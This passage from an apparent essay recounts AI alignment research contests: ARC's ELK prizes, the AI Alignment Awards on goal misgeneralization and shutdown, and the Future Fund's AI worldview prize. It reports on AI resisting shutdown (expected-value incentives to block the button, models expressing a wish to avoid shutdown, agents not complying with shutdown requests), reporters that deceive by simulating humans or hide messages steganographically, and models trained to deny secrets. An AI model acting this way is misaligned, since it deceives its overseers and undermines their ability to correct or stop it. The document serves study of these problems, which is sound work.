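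Another idea is to connect the reporter to a different predictor and see whether the reporter gets confused. An employer who suspects a Chinese translator of making things up could similarly play a recording in Japanese. An honest translator would be baffled, while a fraud would carry on as fluently as before. But a cleverer fraud would check the language first and pretend to be baffled, and a human simulator could likewise check which predictor it was connected to and feign confusion.

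Christiano and colleagues treat each exchange of this kind as a round in a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which the method would fail. Holden Karnofsky, a member of the centre's board, defended this worst-case standard because it gives quick feedback in a field where people can easily spend years on ideas that only seem important. One participant later objected that it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. The standard was still practical for a contest, because it is much easier to agree on a single counterexample than on a probability.

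### The rules

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the worlds its breakers had already used. For example, the predictor's picture of the world may be arbitrarily more complex than a person's, and people may have no way to reveal the tampering after it happens. To win, an entrant had to propose a training method that would work in a world with all nine features, forcing the breaker to add something new. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

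Any proposal that met this standard would earn $5,000. The centre offered its top prize of $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It could award amounts in between for promising ideas it already had, or to entrants who found a new counterexample themselves.

The standard rose during the contest. When several people sent in similar ideas, the centre could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to survive. A proposal good enough to win in early January might therefore earn nothing in February. Harrison had complained of something similar, but these entrants had read the condition before they started. They were less sure about the closing date. The centre first planned to stop at the end of January, perhaps earlier, and one reader was reluctant to start an entry for fear of not finishing in time.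 The final deadline was 15 February.

This partly substituted for a success criterion. Anyone unsure whether an idea got past the list could email an outline and might get a reply ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify." The centre kept the final decision and admitted that the rules "aren't fully precise".

### Sam Marks's continuous reporter

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest sum anyone received, for proposing that the reporter's answers should not jump when the world has barely changed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the idea with a robber who tries repeatedly to steal the diamond, each time raising the screen in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second, and we can suppose that this is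 the first time the whole movement fits between two frames of the video.

The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, and the diamond is gone after both, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. A human simulator's answer changes, because someone watching the ninth video would glimpse the screen and conclude that the diamond was gone, but someone watching the tenth would notice nothing and think it was safe.

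The simulator has to work backwards from the video to the world, which can introduce jumps even where the world changes smoothly. For example, a runner's position on a circular track changes smoothly during a lap, but the fraction of the lap completed, when calculated from that position, drops from nearly one to zero at the starting line.

To use this difference in training, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The natural choice is to compare the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The developers pick pairs of situations with similar activations and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart. They can limit this to questions whose answers ought to vary smoothly, such as where an object is. The simulator would receive a large penalty for the ninth and tenth attempts, and the translator almost none.

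The breaker replies by imagining a predictor that stores its conclusions as a list of sentences, such as "The diamond is on the pedestal." Inserting the word "not" changes very little in the predictor's memory, but it changes the meaning from a safe diamond to a stolen one. A direct translator has to change its answer from yes to no, and the rule penalizes it heavily for the change. If a screen covers the camera, the video is the same in both cases, so the simulator answers yes both times without penalty, and the rule selects the simulator it was supposed to catch.

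Developers might try to repair the proposal by making the predictor store its information more smoothly. However, a smooth description of the world may not always exist, and some events are abrupt. For example, a tiny difference in the speed of a ball rolling up a ridge can determine which valley it is in a few seconds later. The centre did not receive or find a version of the idea that avoids these problems.

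### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The largest group of winning entries tried to make honesty useful. The centre listed 16 of them, including one by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter is rewarded when the guess is good. A direct translator should help the second AI much more than a human simulator, because it reveals what is behind the screen as well as what anyone could infer from the video. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar split the predictor in two, so that the half that makes the prediction learns about the situation only by questioning the reporter.

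The objection is that the reporter can hide messages in its answers, which is called steganography. It could answer "The diamond is safe" to signal one thing and "The diamond's safe" to signal another. Twenty answers with two possible wordings each can carry more than a million messages. The second AI learns the code during training, so the reporter gets its reward even if everything it tells people about the diamond is false.

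Entrants blocked the simplest codes by limiting the reporter to short answers such as yes and no, or by requiring all its answers to fit together so that it could not make each one up separately. The breaker then needed a subtler code. When people cannot tell what has happened, many complete and consistent stories fit the video, and the reporter can encode its message in its choice of story. The centre's extreme example is a question about the dark side of the moon, which the reporter can answer in any way without contradicting its other answers. Banning irrelevant questions does not solve the problem, because once tampering is possible, many questions about the vault itself also have more than one consistent answer.

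The judges' treatment of the hidden-message objection depended on where the reporter would hide the message. They thought a reporter could always vary its wording, so a proposal that failed for this reason got only an honourable mention. Proposals won prizes if they forced the breaker to assume that the reporter could hide a message in its choice of a whole consistent story. This assumption was substantially more pessimistic, because hiding a message that way might not be feasible.

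Six of the listed winners suggested penalising a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor, since a translator and a simulator need different information. Some versions failed because of a counterexample that had the same structure as a published one but was not technically the same. The centre found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether these versions deserved a prize, and was relieved that most of the entries contained other ideas that took more work to refute.

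Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas were among those who proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each new reporter would need only a small adjustment. Many machine learning researchers hope that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest. The breaker imagines a predictor that later acquires an entirely new way of predicting. The reporter then needs a new translator for that part, and simulating a person may be easier than translating honestly.

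### What the centre paid for

The centre received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, which came to $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize. Nobody won the advertised maximum of $50,000, an outcome that forecasters had thought likely but far from certain: Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) gave it a 31 per cent chance of being awarded. After the first results, forecasters on the same site expected about 11 more prizes, and the centre awarded more than 20, according to Metaculus' *How many additional Eliciting Latent Knowledge prizes will be awarded?*

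The centre published a counterexample to every winning approach, though it was not certain that all the counterexamples were realistic. The prizes therefore went to proposals that had failed in an interesting way. Rewarding such proposals makes sense if the sponsor wants to identify the difficulties of a problem, though it would be absurd in a contest for theorems.

Afterwards the centre admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was sure it had made mistakes but did not have time to correct them. It warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value, because many interesting ideas did not meet the formal condition. It did not publish the losing entries but encouraged their authors to. Outsiders can therefore follow the reasons for rejecting a whole type of proposal but cannot check most individual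 decisions. The AI Alignment Prize gave less explanation, with verdicts of one sentence each.

Some entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to the centre, and their number and quality surprised it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

The proposals may have converged because there are only so many sensible approaches, but the contest itself may also have contributed. Everyone had read the same long report, which worked through about a dozen strategies. According to the rules, better training data probably would not be enough, and the centre was most interested in methods that involved looking inside the model. People who start from the same text and the same list of objections tend to try the same next step. One participant later worried that so much attention to ELK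 had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

The centre had announced that a "major purpose" of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that it would not reward only ideas that were new to it. Karnofsky wrote at the time that the contest existed mostly to find people the centre might hire. An entrant who independently arrived at the researchers' own ideas had therefore shown what the centre was looking for. If the purpose had been only to obtain new ideas, $274,000 would have been a high price for the few tricks the contest produced.

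### Newcomers, professionals and a board member

The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people, submitted before 14 January. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people. The center would have paid another $15,000 to Karnofsky, who was ineligible because he was a board member.

Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, but had talked about AI with Christiano for years and had commented on a draft of the report. Karnofsky spent 10 to 15 hours understanding the problem and about as long on the proposals. Much of that time felt like leisure, since Karnofsky could think about ELK on a walk. None of the resulting ideas seemed to Karnofsky like real progress on alignment, but Karnofsky had aimed to understand the report well enough to find fault with it, and succeeded.

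The centre paid out an average of about $1,390 for each proposal it received, including those that won nothing, or roughly $46 to $70 an hour for someone who needed 20 to 30 hours. Most people without Karnofsky's advantages probably needed longer, and they could not count on an average chance of winning. Still, the contest came much closer than most to paying entrants for their time. The centre asked for one move in a game, so an entrant could produce a potential winner within days.

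Established researchers entered, including Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, who worked at DeepMind, and Abram Demski and John Maxwell, who had already won money from the AI Alignment Prize. Newcomers also took part. One early prizewinner had been on the forum LessWrong for about a month and said the award was a reason to try harder. A charity manager with some experience of machine learning but none of technical safety research planned to take a week off work to try. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's first-round announcement said they had spent a lot of time in "blind alleys" while working on the problem but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

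In Berkeley, where many alignment researchers live, people discussed their proposals over meals and at weekend retreats. One participant invited a friend from another city to come and collaborate on ELK. The friend stayed, retrained and later had a research residency at Anthropic. The participant thought the invitation had sped up the friend's career but was not sure by how much. The participant also said that many people came away unsure how ELK fitted into a wider plan for alignment, or what would remain if somebody solved it.

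### Sharing the credit

When the centre announced the contest, it also gave four people retroactive prizes totalling $11,000 for their proposals. David Dalrymple received $5,000 and asked the centre to pass a quarter of it to Scott Viteri. Dalrymple had read a comment by Viteri beforehand, and estimated that reading it had about doubled the chance of having the idea.

The quarter comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. Each contributor receives the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival. If Viteri's comment arrives first, it adds nothing, because it would not have produced the proposal by itself. If it arrives after Dalrymple, it raises the chance of the proposal from a half to one, adding a half. The average is a quarter, or $1,250, which Dalrymple believed the centre had paid.

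Dalrymple's figure was a guess, but few prizewinners can put a number on what they owe to someone else. The calculation gives a share to a person who contributed an early step, which the Clay institute did not do for Hamilton. Viteri then won $10,000 in the first round for a separate proposal.

### Where some of the winners went

Several of the winners whose later work is easy to trace are now prominent in the field. Marks joined Anthropic, where he still researches how to get information out of AI models. Barnes founded METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, now works at the Alignment Research Center itself. If the contest was partly meant to find people to hire, it may have succeeded with Hilton, although he was already a professional researcher.

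Marks is the entrant whose career the contest most plausibly changed, but his later jobs do not show that it did, because someone who could produce one of the best entries might well have gone into alignment anyway. The many winners with no public record in the field are harder to trace, and one of them, known only as "P", asked to remain anonymous.

### Research on ELK in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has solved ELK in the worst case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem the precise formal definition it lacked during the contest and proves that one kind of solution cannot exist. Tom Everitt, who had shared a top award in the AI Alignment Prize, co-wrote the paper.

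Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports include temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot directly check an answer about it. An honest AI would report its best guess, while another might predict which answer the developers would mark as correct. As long as the developers' marks are right throughout training, both get full marks, so a training method based only on the answers gives no advantage to the honest one. The researchers prove that no method of this kind is guaranteed to produce an honest AI, even with perfect feedback during training.

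The theorem concerns certainty, so such training might still work most of the time. It also does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals. The contest's rules had steered entrants towards such methods because the centre suspected that judging behaviour alone would not be enough, and the theorem confirms that suspicion for the worst case.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest practical relative of a contest entry, the natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns a model's activations *h* into a written description *z*, and the reconstructor reads only that description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activations. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².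 This is very similar to rewarding a reporter when a second AI can guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers.

The method recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its activations represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and this finding led the researchers to faulty training data.

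Nothing in the training objective requires the descriptions to be readable, so the hidden-message objection applies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and penalise it for drifting from that style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but people cannot understand. The penalty keeps the text in recognisable English but does not guarantee that it contains no hidden message.

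The descriptions also contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text the model is reading. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the objective, which compares only the numbers, so the verbalizer is not penalized for a false statement if the reconstruction comes out the same. Invented details could also hide a message, as in the harder counterexample of 2022, although ordinary error may explain most of them.

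The contest was probably not necessary for this method, though it may have made the idea more familiar. Marks, the paper's last-listed author, had a winning entry in the contest, but it was about continuity, and the paper's review of related work mentions no contest entry. It does mention another researcher, Chalnev, who independently arrived at nearly the same design at about the same time. Since 16 winning entries had used a similar idea in 2022, people seem to reach it easily once they think about the problem.

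One group of entries proposed training a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, labelled by how careful they were, and then asking for the judgement of an evaluator better than any in the training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains language models on graded levels of oversight in a similar way, and takes the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" from the 2021 report. The centre had objected in 2022 that a model might learn how the training data was produced, and then behave badly when asked for a level of care that could never have occurred in that data. This objection concerns the worst case, so a method can pass many practical tests without answering it.

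Other researchers have set the worst case aside and built examples in which they know the hidden fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, including Marks, trained models to act on a secret while denying it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to extract the secrets was to write the start of a model's reply and let the model continue. This method does not examine the model's internals, and the first counterexample on the contest's list would have defeated it, but it works on the models they tested.

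*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses facts that nobody planted. One of its tests takes English essays by native speakers of nine languages and checks whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal the writer's native language. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 wordings, to check that the information is latent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model that has access to the same internal states and reports on them. Researchers can score all these methods because they know the right answers, but the vault problem is about cases in which nobody knows them.

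The Alignment Research Center moved to more mathematical questions. Its next paper was about formalizing the presumption of independence, the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them. The center hoped this would lead to a way of calculating what a neural network will do from its internal structure. Progress has been slow. The center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods, includes one with only 432 parameters that is still too hard for them, while commercial language models have billions.

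In 2026 the centre returned to contests with a problem that a computer can mark. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for a program that takes a neural network with random weights and estimates its average output. The error decides the score, within a fixed limit on computation. The centre encourages entrants to use AI as much as they like, and describes its earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical" or less central to its research. The total prize money is more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026)

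The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $30,000 for the methods that the judges think most improve their understanding, because a program can score well through careful tuning that teaches nobody anything. These prizes are again at the centre's discretion.

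## The AI Alignment Awards on goal misgeneralization and shutdown

Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 in the AI Alignment Awards for a proposal to prevent AI systems from learning the wrong goals. John Wentworth, a judge, wrote in 2023 that the proposal "isn't particularly promising", which Ruthenis had acknowledged in the entry. But Wentworth admired how well Ruthenis understood one part of the problem. The organisers mainly wanted to find people who could do alignment research, so an entry could win by showing a good grasp of a problem, even without a good solution.

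### Two questions, 500 words

The awards consisted of two contests, which opened in late 2022. One was for ideas on how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization. The other was on the shutdown problem, which is how to make sure that powerful AI systems stay open to being switched off. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They said their main target audience was people who had never done alignment research. An entry needed only 500 words, and the organisers planned to ask promising entrants for a longer version, so that nobody would spend weeks on proofs or experiments before getting feedback. They later moved the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023.

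Entrants could propose a solution to the shutdown problem, define the problem more rigorously, or identify new difficulties with it. Much of the prize money went to the last two kinds of work.

The plan was for undergraduate and graduate students to screen the entries if there were many, and for those that passed to go to four specialists, Wentworth, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco and Nate Soares. Instead, Langosco judged the first round with Thomas Larsen, David Udell and Peter Barnett, and Wentworth, Ngo and Soares judged the second.

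A reader noticed that the official rules on the contest's website gave a different deadline and word limit. The rules also included a scoring scheme that gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed the problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for admitting the proposal's limitations. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version by mistake. It is unclear whether the judges used any of that scheme.

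### The dispute over the judges

One commenter looked up the four specialists and found that they had one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference between them, Langosco's on goal misgeneralization. The commenter thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not get one senior machine learning researcher to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with a contest that had partly measurable criteria, expected the judging to be fair but thought the large sums, subjective criteria and small circle of judges would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers.

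Koen, a commenter who had written several mathematical papers on corrigibility, associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment. Koen wondered what would happen to entries with more modest proposals. This is the more serious objection, because a theory of the problem that the judges share can affect every decision, while a judge with few publications can still recognise good work.

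Koen also thought that researchers had mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility and that the main task left was the political one of forcing companies to use the methods even when this costs them money. A panel that agreed would probably have chosen very different winners. Koen blamed the 2015 paper on which the shutdown contest was based, with Soares as first author, for starting a "myth that corrigibility is super-hard". Other participants doubted that proofs about simplified agents settled much about real ones.

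The organisers answered that they had picked people who had thought hard about these two problems, which few researchers had done. They considered the panel reasonably well credentialed and said attracting established researchers was not their main aim. All else being equal, they would have preferred precise grading and a more diverse panel, but they said many core problems in alignment were not yet "sufficiently well-operationalized" for precise criteria. The first commenter was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60 per cent of people in their own lab would react badly to the panel.

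The organisers were right not to grade entries by a fixed measure of corrigibility, since any such measure would have prejudged the question. But when a problem is vague, it is better to have judges who disagree with each other, because no test can correct a bias they share. Koen volunteered to judge, and the first commenter offered to suggest names. The organisers welcomed both offers, but all three second-round judges came from the original list.

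### What the judges rewarded

The organisers received 118 submissions. Akash (2023), in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, announced the results on 13 July.

| Winner | Contest | Prize | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Theorems on why useful agents interfere with a shutdown button, and a remedy |
| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 | A mathematical framework for how systems pick up the wrong goal |
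| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive requirements conflict |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 | Explaining an agent through a series of ever simpler circuits |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | Making shutdown valuable to the agent as a way to correct its beliefs |
| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | Shutdown | $6,000 | Using language models to write tests of language models |
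| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 | Predicting what people value from their reasons for valuing it |

These seven prizes total $61,000. The announcement also reports five honourable mentions of $1,000 each but lists six recipients, one of whom asked for anonymity. About one submission in 17 won a final prize, compared with one in six for the ELK contest.

Ruthenis's entry starts from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours people who pass on their genes, but it gave them love for their children, which usually leads to the same result. Ruthenis argues that training, too, instils values that usually lead to the intended goal, and that each new value a system learns depends on the values it already has. If so, nobody can predict a system's final goal without following its training step by step.

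De Font-Reaulx argued that people can predict each other's preferences in new situations because they know the reasons behind them. Someone who knows that a friend cycles to work for the exercise can guess that the friend would rather take the stairs than the lift. An AI that learned this structure might be able to predict human preferences about situations it had never encountered. Wentworth found the idea new and interesting but noted that the paper did little to develop it technically. Ngo called Oitavén de Sousa's entry rough but potentially promising. Soares thought even Thornley's entry should have been "significantly more distilled".

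The judges' comments suit a contest for finding researchers, since someone who can explain why their own idea fails may well have a better one later. The announcement also asked anyone proposing a solution to the shutdown problem to describe how it might fail, and the winners were unusually frank about weaknesses in their abstracts. But judges assess an entrant's understanding partly by comparing the entry with their own view of the problem. The choice of judges therefore matters more in a contest that rewards understanding than in one that rewards a working method. Soares commented on the entries that won the two largest shutdown prizes, and both extend his 2015 paper. That could reflect a preference for his own approach, although the contest had told everyone to start from that paper.

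Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen won a prize for research that Anthropic had produced independently of the contest. The researchers had language models write 154 sets of test questions and used them to compare models of different sizes. Larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and further training on human ratings made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. This was useful evidence, which Thornley later cited. In 2018, readers of the AI Alignment Prize had complained that Everitt and Hutter's work was also not a product of the contest that rewarded it.

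Perez had also advised the awards, so the organisers divided the $6,000 among the other three and disclosed the conflict with the results. This removed the financial conflict but did not show whether the connection had helped the entry. Perez was not among the advisers the organisers had thanked at the launch.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Corrigibility, as Soares and his co-authors described it in 2015, is broader because it also requires an agent to repair broken safety measures and not to deceive its programmers.

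Suppose an agent expects to score 10 on its own goal if it keeps running and 2 if somebody presses the shutdown button. If the agent does nothing, the chance of a press is 50 per cent. It can cut this chance to 10 per cent by interfering, or raise it to 90 per cent.

- If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- If it tries to prevent a press, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.
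- If it tries to cause one, it expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed. If the 10 and the 2 were swapped, it would try to get the button pressed. The 2015 paper showed that agents that maximise expected value in this way often have such incentives. Thornley's first theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) gives a similar result for a wider class of agents.

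An agent that valued the two outcomes exactly equally would have no reason to interfere. But a slight improvement to either outcome would make the agent prefer it. The second theorem suggests that an agent able to tell better outcomes from worse ones, as a useful agent must, will often prefer one of the two.

The third theorem is about patience. In the example, interfering gains the agent 3.2. If that gain is ten steps away and the agent values it 10 per cent less for each step of delay, the agent will sacrifice up to about 1.1 now to secure it. If the reduction is only 1 per cent per step, it will sacrifice up to 2.9. Developers want patient agents for long projects, but these agents will also sacrifice the most to interfere with the button.

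The theorems are useful for design because an agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of their assumptions. In the contest entry, Thornley went through the assumptions to look for one that developers could safely give up.

### Agents that do not mind when they stop

Thornley chose to drop completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing two options always either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer offers an extra $100, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would then prefer the better offer. Philosophers call being torn in this way a preferential gap. Thornley proposes giving agents such a gap between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times, and ordinary preferences between those in which it comes at the same time.

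Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that, under some further conditions, an agent like this behaves roughly as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. The agent judges an action by how well things would go for each length of time it might run. Blocking the shutdown button takes effort and improves none of these results, so it is not worth doing.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a way to train such agents. Their agents collected coins on small grids with a button that delayed shutdown. On one grid, an agent could reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent has a reason to press the button every time. The researchers wanted an agent that pressed it half the time and collected the most valuable coin it could reach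 in either case.

The agent played each grid repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward for collecting a coin in round *i* was

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this one. The number λ is less than 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer run four times in a row. In the fifth round, the best coin earns 0.9² = 0.81 on another long run but 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, on a short one. The agent cannot remember which length is due, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

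On grids they had never seen, two versions of the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means an even split. They also collected 11 and 18 per cent more than ordinary agents, measured as a share of what was available for the run length they chose. A language model picking from written options scored 0.96 for randomness and always chose the best option for the length. These results are early, since picking one of five listed actions is much simpler than the work companies now give to AI agents.

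In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to both the theorems and the remedy. He argues that the first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that receives an urgent request to shut down learns that carrying on may be disastrous, and it may also care about what people want. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as proof that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring to a developer, who cannot yet be sure that an agent cares about people's wishes. Koen had also pointed out in the discussion of the contest that an agent that defers because it is uncertain may defer less as it learns more.

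The objection to the remedy is that it reduces the reward an agent collects. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 1,000, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 501, about half of what an ordinary agent gets. Cullen and colleagues compare an agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose, so their usefulness scores don't include this loss. They chose that measure deliberately, because an agent that always took the longer run would have the preference they were trying to remove. The loss would matter little in jobs where people decide how long an agent runs, but a lot in jobs where a good agent ought to extend its own run.

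### Snyder's impossible bet

Snyder's proof in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland. An agent can bet on either country to win, and a winning bet pays 1. A courier has to deliver the bet to one of the two countries, where he will also urge the king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10 per cent chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. The agent has four options, since it can make either bet and send the courier to either country.

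| Courier goes to | Bet on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The designer wants the agent to bet well without caring who wins, just as a designer might want an AI not to care whether somebody shuts it down. Snyder states this as two conditions. The "sane pure bets" condition requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected value when two actions leave the chances of victory the same. The "weak indifference" condition requires it to prefer one action to another if the first is better whichever country wins, so an agent that meets this condition never pays to change the odds.

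Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland and bet on Northland. The first condition requires it to switch the bet to Southland, which raises the expected value from 0.1 to 0.8. The second then requires it to send the courier to Southland instead, because that saves the fee of 0.1 whoever wins. But the courier's visit makes Southland likely to lose, so the first condition now requires the agent to bet on Northland. The second then requires it to save the fee again by sending the courier to Northland, which was the original plan. The agent prefers each plan to the one before it and never reaches a best one.

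Snyder shows how to construct a similar problem for any goal under which two outcomes differ in value. Any solution to the shutdown problem must therefore break one of the two conditions or leave the agent with circular preferences. The design in the 2015 paper breaks the first. A paperclip-making agent built that way would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

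One reader argued that a safe agent should violate the first condition. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or by releasing a virus that also makes people love the AI. Shutdown is very unlikely in either case, so an agent that meets the condition would choose the virus if it worked faster. Another reader rejected indifference as a goal, arguing that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to.

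Thornley's proposed agents also break the first condition. Suppose the uncertain event is whether shutdown comes early or late, with the same payoffs as in the war. The simplest version of the agent ignores the probabilities and adds the values in the two middle columns. The bets on the country the courier visits score 1.0 and the others 0.8, so the agent chooses a bet with an expected value of 0.1 when it could have had 0.8, although it does avoid going round in circles.

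### Who continued, and why

Elliott Thornley has worked on the shutdown problem ever since. A Future of Life Institute profile, written after Thornley moved to MIT, describes it as the philosopher's main focus so far, and Thornley said in an online discussion of having "switched to working on AI safety full-time". The later work includes both theory and tests of existing models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and found that none of the seven models tested complied in every case.

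Thornley may have had reasons for the switch besides the prize. After finishing a doctorate at Oxford in 2022, Thornley worked on coherence and corrigibility as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and started a research post at Oxford the same year. These positions could have supported the research without the $16,000. Thornley is a poor example of someone whom only an open contest could have found, because a fellowship committee had also selected Thornley.

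The contest rewarded expertise from outside machine learning. The University of Oxford's profile of Thornley lists earlier papers on population ethics, including one on imprecise exchange rates. Philosophers in that field often discuss pairs of outcomes where neither is better but the two are not equal. The idea behind the remedy is very close to this.

Jan Betley, who received one of the $1,000 honourable mentions for corrigibility, later led the team that discovered emergent misalignment. The team found that training a language model in one bad behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into code, can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The discovery came from experiments on language models, and there is no obvious reason to credit the award for it. Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen were already running experiments of this kind when they won.

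Other participants are harder to trace. One commenter on the results said that taking part had forced them to read more about how complex alignment is. There is little public record of further work by Oitavén de Sousa and Nelson on their entries. Snyder's proof appeared on LessWrong under the name Audere on 2 May 2023, the day after the deadline. Thornley, another winner, linked to it in a 2024 post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*.

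## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its estimates about advanced AI by a large enough amount. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy then ran a similar but smaller contest and paid out $225,000. Its organiser said afterwards that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton".

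### The Future Fund's offer

Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that others had not examined closely enough, and that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He published his own probabilities for three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

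| Statement | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or something comparably bad | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either the 2043 estimate or the catastrophe estimate below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, $200,000 for a standard critique of its position, and at least six smaller prizes of $15,000 or $50,000.

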